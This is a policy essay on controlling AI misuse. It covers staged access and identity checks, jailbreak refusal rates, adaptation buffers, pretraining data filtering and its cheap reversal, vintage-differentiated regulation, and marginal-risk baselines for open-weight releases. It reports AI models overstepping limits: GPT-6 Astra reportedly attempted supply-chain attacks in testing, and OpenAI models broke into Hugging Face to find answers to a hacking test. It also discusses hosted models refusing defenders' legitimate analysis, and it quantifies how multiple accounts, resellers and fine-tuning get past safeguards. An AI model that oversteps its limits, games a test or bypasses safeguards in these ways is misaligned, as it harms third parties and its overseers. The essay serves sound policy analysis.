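Few of the attacks that companies suffer seem to be of this kind. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attackers exploiting old weaknesses in the autumn wave of AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC added that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Restricting Astra does not prevent those attacks. It prevents some more ambitious ones, but only until an open-weight model can carry them out too.

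### Identity checks and staged access

Using the model for a typical break-in costs $168, which will deter hardly anyone. The provider therefore has to decide who may use the model and for what.

OpenAI bases part of that decision on a rating of each model's hacking ability. It rates a model "Critical", the top level, if the model can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol was one level lower, at "High". AISI considers its results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models.

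Staged access means giving a few trusted organisations a model before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to Mozilla and other defenders of important software. OpenAI's first stage for GPT-6 Astra was much shorter. OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations and planned to add all paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days.

After that, the protection depends mostly on what the model refuses and how closely the provider watches each account. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

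Those rates matter much more if the provider can also limit how often somebody tries. Suppose each attempt against Astra has an independent 8.5% chance of working, and the provider closes an account after three suspicious requests. An attacker with one account then gets through 23% of the time (1 − 0.915^3). If he can open ten accounts, he has 30 attempts and gets through 93% of the time. An identity check makes the second account harder to open by requiring something he can't easily produce twice, such as a passport or a company registration. With GPT-5.6 Sol, three attempts would have been enough 79% of the time, so identity checks would have added much less.

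Real attempts are not independent. A jailbreak that works once will often work again, and attackers share the ones they find. But an intrusion takes many requests, so an attacker who gets past one refusal can still run into another. OpenAI has made its safeguards better at connecting separate conversations, which should help against an attacker who splits the job into innocent-looking pieces.

The provider can also treat customers differently. OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence when they come from accounts it assesses as higher risk. A provider might not want to do this for everybody because it would turn away too many legitimate requests. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million requests about security are malicious, and the stricter setting wrongly refuses 2% of the legitimate ones. Applied to everyone, it would wrongly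 refuse about 20,000 requests. If flagged accounts send 1% of the legitimate requests and half of the malicious ones, applying the setting only to them would wrongly refuse about 200 requests and still cover 500 malicious ones.

All of this depends on the customer being the person who uses the model. When attackers buy access from illegal resellers, as some did in the autumn, the reseller passes the identity check and the provider doesn't know who the buyer is. An account used by dozens of strangers probably looks unusual because it sends requests at all hours about unrelated targets, but the provider has to notice and act before the buyers finish their attacks. Even when customers are honest, a provider may not know enough about them to apply strict access rules, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it could not check nationalities.

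An attacker who switches to a resold account still uses the new model, so in the formula the switch counts as an imperfection in the control, not as substitution. If resellers let a third of blocked attackers back in, the control would prevent about 61% of the harm, against a ceiling of 91%.

### What a few months are worth

Controls on the newest models could do much to prevent attacks like the one on Zero Energy, but they will be able to do less once an open-weight model can carry out such attacks. Toner argues that the time until then is valuable if defenders use this "adaptation buffer" to prepare.

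On cybersecurity, Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences, paying for defensive tools built with the best models available, and planning how the economy would recover from major attacks. For biology, her suggestions include screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many strains, and building better systems for detecting outbreaks. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and means these as examples.

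She sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Limited restrictions can delay when everyone has an ability, and better forecasts can let defenders start earlier. When she wrote, she believed the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers' tests had given clear enough warning.

An estimate from the evaluation group METR gives a rough idea of how much difference a delay makes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work by a skilled person, that it completes half the time. They found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If attackers get each model d months after defenders do, the defenders' best model has a time horizon longer by a factor of:

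2^(d/3.6)

A delay of 7.2 months is two doublings, so the factor is four. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and the table shows how many hours attackers' models would reach at the same moment with various delays.

| Delay | Factor | Attackers' time horizon when defenders have 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 | 26 hours |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 22 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2 | 13.5 hours |
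| 7.2 months | 4 | 6.75 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

The few days' head start that OpenAI gave the first organisations to get GPT-6 Astra was therefore worth very little by this measure. Nearly five months passed between Mythos Preview in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, a factor of about 2.5.

METR's tasks are mostly software work rather than attacks, and hacking ability may grow at a different speed. If it doubles every six months, as Lyptus Research has estimated, a 7.2-month delay gives a factor of 2.3 in task length instead of four. A model that can handle tasks four times as long also isn't necessarily four times as useful to a defender, since some of the most useful repairs are short.

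Access controls on a new hosted frontier model stop attackers from using it during the months before an open-weight equivalent appears. Without the controls, anyone with an account could attack with the model on the day of its release, and defenders would have no head start. The controls don't slow open-weight developers, so extending the head start beyond those months would require slowing open releases as well.

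The delay keeps pS, the old model's chance of success, low for some months. When a comparable open-weight model comes out, pS rises and the ceiling falls, but the repairs defenders made in the meantime remain.

Software makers have used the time to fix flaws. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux's core had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software makers had already released record numbers of fixes over the summer, well before the NCSC noticed the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

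The organisations that have to install those fixes are less dependable. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. If 10% of the organisations still vulnerable repaired their systems each month, a delay of 7.2 months would protect 53% of them. If only 1% did, it would protect 7%. These rates are invented, but they show that the value of a delay depends heavily on how quickly organisations install fixes.

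Giving defenders the better model does not automatically solve this. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), David Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, argues that attackers can hand work to AI more freely than defenders can. He says an attack has an obvious sign of success, such as malicious software reporting back to its owner, so a program can keep trying until it works. Defence often has no such signal. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off every employee working from home. Someone has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it, which takes time however good the model is.

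Chismon's point seems strongest for repairs to a company's own network and weaker for finding flaws in software, where Mozilla's engineers could test a suspected bug before changing anything. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports of new threats, and improving security in traditional ways in the meantime. The NCSC also gave plain advice after the Zero Energy results, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours.

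Toner accepts that the buffer could be too short. She worries, for example, that somebody will find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to demonstrating this when it more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score by further training alone. A buffer can therefore end before any new base model appears.

### Casual misuse of the product people already have

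Many people misuse AI only because a product in front of them makes it easy, as the surge of sexualised images from Grok showed. For people like this, s is small, and it matters little how good the old models are. Stronger refusals can therefore make a large difference. OpenAI's jailbreak tests concern hacking, but the two refusal rates can serve as examples of a weaker and a stronger control in the earlier image-abuse case, where the ceiling was 91% for casual abusers and 20% for determined ones:

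| Group | Harm prevented if the control stops 59% of attempts | Harm prevented if it stops 91.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Casual abusers | 54% | 83% |
| Determined abusers | 12% | 18% |

The better control prevents another 30% or so of the harm among casual misusers and about 6% among determined ones. A developer that tested its refusal training only against experts would miss most of this benefit. Casual misusers may also be easier to stop than the rates suggest, because jailbreak tests count requests from people trying to trick the model, whereas many casual misusers presumably give up at the first refusal.

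This protection could disappear if somebody packages an old model so that switching takes no effort. "Undressing" websites have already done this for images, and something similar is happening in hacking. The NCSC attributes much of the autumn rise in attacks to ready-made frameworks, which are programs that direct an AI model through the stages of an attack. Security professionals originally developed such software to test their clients' defences. Artex, the framework receiving most attention at the time, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. Someone who could not have organised an intrusion with an open-weight model alone may manage it with one of these programs.

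When switching gets this easy, s for casual misusers rises toward its value for determined ones. Authorities can still act against the operator of an app or website, but this is harder with a free framework that people run themselves.

### Harm from a new model's own conduct

Developers sometimes defend a release by arguing that people could already do the same harm with existing models. This can be a good argument about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't apply when the model does something nobody asked for.

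Suppose a company asks an AI agent to tidy up its online accounts. The agent comes across a supplier's password, uses it, and deletes some of the supplier's files. This agent caused the loss and no criminal was involved, so it doesn't matter that a criminal could have done the same with an older agent.

Some real cases are close to this. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four developers (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) got into real systems. Martin reports that they usually needed only simple methods, such as reusing exposed login details. An old model could probably have done that too, so pS/pF for these break-ins may be close to one. That would make the ceiling low for a deliberate attack, but here it is high because nobody switches to an old model to get a less obedient agent, so s is close to zero.

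A few customers might still switch to an old model for other reasons, for example because monitoring makes the new agent slower. Suppose a provider's agents do 50 million tasks a month and take a harmful, unauthorised step in one task out of 10,000, causing 5,000 incidents. New training and monitoring cut the rate by 90%, but 2% of the work moves to an old model that still has the original rate. The new agents then cause 490 incidents and the old model 100, so the controls prevent 88% of the original 5,000.

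The timing of these controls matters as much as their strength. The summer's cases happened during testing, so checks on customers would not have prevented them. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra behaved as intended, using an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the model. OpenAI also monitors the full record of what its agents do, including the chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts).

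It is doubtful whether such measures work well enough. OpenAI describes Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within the limits of a task. But Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests found that the model overstepped those limits and that there were gaps in the monitoring. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that many other programs rely on, so a single attack could affect people who have never used the model. Both accounts could be true, since a model can behave better on average and still occasionally do serious damage. For this kind of harm, then, what new controls can achieve depends on their quality and hardly at all on old models.

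The ceiling will fall if companies move their work to open-weight agents, which a developer can't correct for every user after a fault is found. A smaller share of incidents would then come from hosted models, which lowers u.

Preparation is also a less reliable fallback here than for misuse. Toner applies her argument about adaptation buffers only to people misusing AI. She notes that societies have long experience of dangerous tools spreading to bad actors but none of machines more capable than their makers, and she is much less confident that adapting as problems arise would be enough with such machines.

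### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of new open-weight models

Users can remove refusals from a downloaded model and ignore any access controls around it. A developer who wants to publish weights therefore needs a safeguard that still works when someone tries to remove it. The most promising safeguard so far is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

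O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted the models to know ordinary biology but not the kind of biology that might help somebody make a weapon. To find the relevant documents, they used a two-stage filter:

- A program looked for terms on a blocklist and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. More than 90% passed at this stage.
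- A small AI model read the rest and judged whether they were really about dangerous topics.

The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a version on more strictly filtered data, skipping the second stage and removing every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of the total.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with exam questions on related but harmless topics, since testing real weapons knowledge would be dangerous. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on these multiple-choice questions, so they removed the ones that other models could guess. On a harder version, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably drop.

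O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of text. A few hundred steps are usually enough for attackers to undo safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can accidentally weaken those added safeguards, did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

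The *Deep Ignorance* safeguard is impressively hard to reverse compared with earlier methods, but doing so is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that it would take about ten hours on one high-end chip and cost roughly $50.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data, rather than computing, to be the main obstacle. They suggest that a good dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They base this on the wider project that supplied their biology papers and questions, which cost more than $200,000 but also covered hacking and chemistry. Collecting truly dangerous material could take rarer expertise. But an attacker who already has a good dataset needs only the $50 and some skill at training models.

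Attackers may easily get the data they need to restore capabilities that developers filtered out of specialised biological models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict the properties of proteins, but left viral proteins out of the training data. The filtering worked moderately well, making the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins while hardly changing their performance on other proteins. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, with almost none on the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. Scientists have published the sequences of enormous numbers of viral proteins, so an attacker would not have to collect them.

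In the protein models, the cost of restoring the filtered knowledge rose with the size of the model. It might be considerably higher for a frontier model, though nobody has tested filtering on one in this way. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text while repeatedly adjusting its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with a billion weights, restoring the knowledge then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, the cost would rise from $50 to about $1,000, which would discourage a curious student but not a criminal group.

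A user can also get round the filter without training the model, by giving it the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a summary of the relevant paper before each question, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. The added danger may therefore be small, though it is probably larger for a novice who can find papers but not understand them.

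Filtering training data works far better against harms that require specific knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, than against behaviour that requires no special knowledge. A model can learn such specific knowledge only from a small part of its training data, which a filter can remove. But filtering out offensive text has not reliably made models harder to turn offensive, and no filter could stop a model that writes good business letters from writing a fake letter from a bank. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Hacking is probably hard to filter too, because programmers need to understand the same flaws to fix them.

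Data filtering also withholds knowledge from scientists who have good reasons to want it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could train that knowledge back in fairly cheaply, but that this would be expensive for an outsider. A company could then publish the filtered model for anyone to download and offer the complete one as a hosted service to researchers whose identity it has checked.

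But even an irreversible filter would protect people only as long as every comparable open-weight model had one. In the formula, pS is the chance of success with the best old model available. Filtering a new open-weight model keeps that release from raising pS, but it can't lower pS. That is why Stability AI's filter on Stable Diffusion 2.0 did so little while version 1.5 was still available. For laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b and several Chinese models have been available since 2025, so filtering a new model can withhold only information that those models can't already provide.

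If no open-weight model has a piece of knowledge yet, releasing a single model that has it is enough to end the protection. Suppose ten developers were about to publish comparable models, and each had an independent 90% chance of filtering the knowledge out properly. The chance that all ten would succeed is about 35%. Even if they did, one person with the right data could restore the knowledge in any of the ten models and upload the altered copy for others to use.

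## How rules and releases change the stock

Filtering a new model's training data, or training the model to refuse more requests, makes older models more attractive to some people. Economists have studied a similar problem with cars and power plants since at least the early 1980s. When a law makes new equipment more expensive and exempts what people already own, owners keep the old equipment longer.

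Each new open-weight model makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison, so a long series of releases could create a serious risk even if no single release seemed to add much.

### Why owners keep exempt equipment longer

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) reviews rules that set stricter standards for products that enter service later. American laws on air pollution, car safety and building design all contain such rules. Legislators like them partly because adding pollution controls to a new plant is usually cheaper than refitting an old one, and partly because the future owners of unbuilt plants cannot lobby against a rule as existing owners can. Stricter standards for later AI models have a simpler justification, because nobody can refit weights that other people have already downloaded.

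In Stavins's basic model, a firm buys a machine, pays more to maintain it every year, and scraps it when maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. Suppose that annual maintenance starts at nothing and rises by c dollars each year, and that the firm scraps the machine after T years. The machine must then earn cT a year, or cT² over its life. Maintenance takes half of that. If competition leaves no profit, the other half just covers the purchase price, M. Leaving out interest, this gives:

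T = √(2M/c)

If a machine costs $10,000 and c is $200, the firm keeps it for 10 years. If a new rule adds $2,100 to the price, the firm keeps it for 11 years. Firms wait to buy new machines until a machine earns $2,200 a year instead of $2,000, and at those earnings an old machine is worth running for another year.

A stricter rule for new machines can even raise pollution for a while, if new machines would have been cleaner than old ones even without the rule. Stavins describes a 1982 study in which the economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated that stricter American standards for new cars would reduce their sales by 2% to 5% over five years, as people kept their old cars. He also estimated that carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1% higher for the first four years, then 4.5% lower by 1990, once enough old cars had gone.

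Power plants last much longer than cars, so the effect lasts longer too. The American New Source Review programme requires new coal-fired boilers to have expensive equipment for removing sulphur dioxide, but exempts existing boilers. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, 15% of boilers would retire within ten years rather than 34%. The exempt boilers also ran for around 1,150 more hours a year. The paper estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide causes up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

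### What carries over to AI

Weights do not wear out, so rising maintenance costs never force anyone to retire a model. People give up a model because a better one appears, usually within months. Stavins expects exemptions to do the most harm where equipment is slow both to wear out and to go out of date. AI models meet only the first condition. A new rule should therefore prolong the use of an old model only briefly among people who want the best results, and much longer among people for whom it is good enough, such as a fraudster writing e-mails.

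Everyone who buys a new car pays for its pollution controls, but a new AI model's refusals mainly affect the people whose requests it refuses. Those people can keep both models and use the old one only for what the new one refuses. This is more like running an old boiler for more hours than delaying its retirement.

For deliberate misuse, this switching can cancel out the benefit of a control but will rarely make the harm greater than before, because the old model is usually no better at the task. For accidents, a safeguard that annoys honest customers could increase the total harm by driving them to a less reliable model. In an invented example, new AI agents cause 10 harmful incidents in every 100,000 tasks, and an older agent causes 100. A safeguard halves the new agents' rate but makes them so slow that companies move 6% of their work to the old agent. The new agents then cause 4.7 incidents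 and the old one causes 6, so the total rises from 10 to 10.7. The safeguard would still reduce the total if companies moved less than about 5% of the work.

Some rules for new products also apply to old ones that somebody has changed enough. Under New Source Review, an old plant loses its exemption if its owner makes a major modification that increases its emissions. Stavins explains that this discouraged owners from making old plants more efficient. Under a similar EU rule, somebody who modifies a general-purpose AI model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant. But a company that spends heavily on improving an old model could come under the rule.

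### Why people stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is probably the best test of whether a safeguard on a new model leads people to keep using an older one. Stability AI filtered pornography out of the training data and released the model in November 2022, about five weeks after version 1.5.

Many users complained that the new version was worse, and not only at making sexual images. The filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users found that the model drew human figures badly. Stability AI had also replaced the part of the model that interprets written descriptions. The replacement recognised fewer artists' names, so it was harder to get a picture in a particular artist's style. Within two weeks the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a looser filter.

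Version 1.5 was still popular well into 2024, among both ordinary users and offenders. These users had mostly kept using the model they already had, rather than going back to it from a newer one.

The filter only partly explains why users stayed with version 1.5. It gave people who wanted sexual images a direct reason to stay, as the forum user's complaint about the newer version shows. Other people disliked the poor human figures, which were a side effect of the filter, and the missing artists' styles, which had nothing to do with safety. Version 2.1 loosened the filter but did not win most users over, which also suggests that other things mattered. These included version 1.5's ability to run on modest computers and its growing collection of adapters, which did not work with version 2.0.

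Many users who made pictures of real people stayed with the old model for nearly two years, until they could get higher quality from Flux, which also allowed such pictures.

### Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2

When hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the break-in of July 2026, the staff switched to a new open-weight model rather than an old one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and spread through several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend. The log of their actions had more than 17,000 events and was full of real attack commands, and the hosted models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

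With GLM-5.2, the staff did in hours what would usually take days. Z.ai had published the weights on 16 June, a month before Hugging Face's account of the incident. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks. The refusals therefore led Hugging Face to use the newest suitable model that the providers did not control.

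The refusals seem to have been the main cause of the switch. Quality and cost are unlikely explanations. The staff tried the hosted models first, so they presumably expected those to do the job well, and GLM-5.2 is expensive to run. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 753 billion weights in 1.51 terabytes, more than 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Privacy is a more plausible explanation, since Hugging Face counts it as a benefit that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its own systems. But the company calls this a second benefit, and it was initially willing to send the log to outside providers.

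The attackers were OpenAI's own models. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to an internal hacking test they were taking. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack. Its business is hosting open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

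A criminal with the same skills and hardware could have made the same switch, but a casual user would have had to find a company that offered GLM-5.2 as a service.

Gomes expects restrictions to push demand towards providers outside Western regulation, and Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model fits that prediction. Much of his evidence is about computer chips rather than models. For example, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that well-funded buyers will get round a restriction, but it is weak evidence of how many ordinary users would switch models after a refusal.

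If more customers switch to open-weight models because hosted ones refuse more requests, open-weight developers have more reason to release new versions. The stock of released models would then be larger as well as more heavily used, though nobody appears to have measured this effect.

### Measuring what a new model adds

Before publishing weights, a developer or a government can ask how much harm the new model would make possible that people could not already do. This is the model's marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

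1. Say who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Some writers on biological weapons, for instance, showed that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not that this added anything to what was already on the internet.

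They then assessed two harms themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for programs that search for software flaws, because attackers already had such programs, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully in this way. They judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned image model made it much easier for those without skill. The models could also run on a phone or laptop, which made it impractical to stop them spreading.

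Both answers depend on when the comparison was made. The finding on software flaws is from February 2024, and by autumn 2026 GLM-5.3 was building working attacks on Firefox. For images, the added risk from a new release has instead fallen. Stable Diffusion added a lot compared with Photoshop, but another image generator of similar quality would add little for a determined abuser now that Stable Diffusion and Flux are available. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this limit on new safeguards, warning that "already-released models will continue to be misused".

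They also say their method doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

The US government adopted the idea in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had to report to the president on open-weight models. NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

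- It is greater with open weights than with a closed model of the same kind.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

The last condition takes already released models into account. If gpt-oss-20b can already write a fake bank e-mail, the same ability in next year's open-weight model does not count under this condition. NTIA reasons that restrictions work best on models developers have not yet released, so a government should ask whether those models would add substantially to the existing ones.

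NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not by itself make it wise to publish another. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence and keep the option of restricting some models later.

This advice is difficult to follow because the evidence tends to arrive late. NTIA notes that researchers mostly study models after their release. Their results therefore show how dangerous existing models are, but not how much danger the next one will add.

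### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

A developer can do better because it can test a model before anyone else has it. Petropoulos and colleagues report that OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss release in July 2025 to run more safety tests. The company fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, as an attacker might after downloading it, and compared the results with those of existing models.

On the biology questions described earlier, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model. Two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* identifies them as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2.

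Under NTIA's last condition, these scores suggest that the release added little, since anyone could already download the two Chinese models. Even though gpt-oss scored 1.2 points lower than OpenAI's closed model, it could easily pose a higher risk. OpenAI could monitor people who used the closed model and close their accounts, but it could do neither to people running gpt-oss.

The scores also do not show that the level all these models had reached was safe. If DeepSeek R1-0528 gives a novice real help with a pathogen, a model that scores the same probably does too.

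Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI based its decision on "a moving target", using its own criteria and with no outside oversight. DeepSeek R1-0528 had been released only that May, and the same gpt-oss model would probably have looked like a much bigger step if OpenAI had compared it with the open models of a year earlier. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Any developer comparing a new model with the open models available by then would have included gpt-oss in the comparison.

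### When small steps add up

An example with invented numbers shows how far a moving baseline can drift. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 novices who attempt a dangerous laboratory task succeed with the internet alone. Developers then publish six open-weight models, each allowing 5 more successes than the one before. A safety rule forbids any release that adds more than 10.

| Best open-weight model | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added to the previous level | Added to the internet alone |
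|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 35 | 5 | 15 |
| Model 4 | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Model 5 | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| Model 6 | 50 | 5 | 30 |

If developers compare each model with the previous one, all six pass, and the number of successes rises from 20 to 50. Only Models 1 and 2 pass if the comparison is with the internet alone. Every developer could honestly compare its model with the previous one and still contribute to a total increase that the rule would have forbidden in a single step.

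Testing makes this worse because small increases are hard to detect. In a trial with 1,000 novices in each group, chance would typically shift the difference between two groups by about 8 successes. An increase of 5 would be almost impossible to distinguish from no increase, so a developer could truthfully report finding no significant added risk. A trial could easily detect the total increase of 30, but only if it compared Model 6 with the internet alone.

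The argument for the moving baseline is that withholding a model prevents only the successes that model would have added. Suppose the developer of Model 3 withholds it. Measured against the fixed baseline of the internet alone, this appears to prevent 15 successes per 1,000 attempts, but it prevents only 5 because people can still use Model 2. If a rival releases Model 4 six months later, that benefit ends, and honest users have gone without Model 3 in the meantime. A government that used the fixed baseline to estimate the value of a ban would overstate it threefold.

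The objection and the defence concern different decisions. The moving baseline is correct for estimating what one company would achieve by holding back one model. But it is nearly useless for deciding how much risk a society should accept from all open-weight models together, because it never measures their total risk. If every developer had observed the fixed limit, the best open-weight model would have stayed at 30 successes instead of 50, a result no developer could have achieved alone.

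A fixed baseline still has to account for better defences. If DNA screening halved everyone's chance of success, Model 6 would allow 25 successes, which is within the original limit, so it makes more sense to limit the amount of harm than the model's ability. But such a limit works only if developers measure the same thing. The *Taxonomy* paper notes that shared baselines are often difficult to establish. It proposes that evaluators state in advance the skills, money and time they assume an attacker has, since a model that doesn't help a trained virologist might help a student a lot. Petropoulos and colleagues want common standards, with stricter conditions for releasing more capable models.

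The choice of baseline matters less for harms where old models are already good enough, such as still images of abuse and bulk fraud. A fixed limit would have been useful for these in 2022, but most of the increase in capability has already happened. The choice matters much more in biology and advanced hacking, where later open-weight models could still add a lot.

### Clauses that respond to rivals

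In their own safety policies, companies usually promise specific safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a fixed threshold of ability in biology or hacking. Some of these policies include a marginal-risk clause, which allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without such safeguards.

OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

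The reasoning is the same as for withholding a model. If criminals can already get the ability from a rival, a company with strict safeguards may lose customers while preventing little harm. This is often true for determined users, but the argument is much less convincing for casual ones, who may never look for the rival's model. In the image-abuse example above, a perfect control prevented 91% of the harm from casual abusers, even though all of them could get an old model that worked nearly as well. A company that dropped its safeguards because determined abusers had an alternative would give up that benefit.

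Under such clauses, one careless release might also lead a second company to relax its rules, and a third might then cite both to justify relaxing its own. A company could also overestimate what the rival's model can do, or too readily believe an estimate that suits it.

The European Commission's AI Office discussed the clauses on 17 July 2026 with companies that have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office said companies could use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures.

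That evidence should include whether the rival's model is hosted or open-weight. The provider of a hosted model can fix or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A company that had weakened its own safeguards in response to the rival's model would then have no reason to keep them weak. If the rival has published the weights, the ability will remain available to anyone who can run the model. This makes the case for an exception stronger, but only for users who would switch to the released model and only for tasks at which it is about as good.
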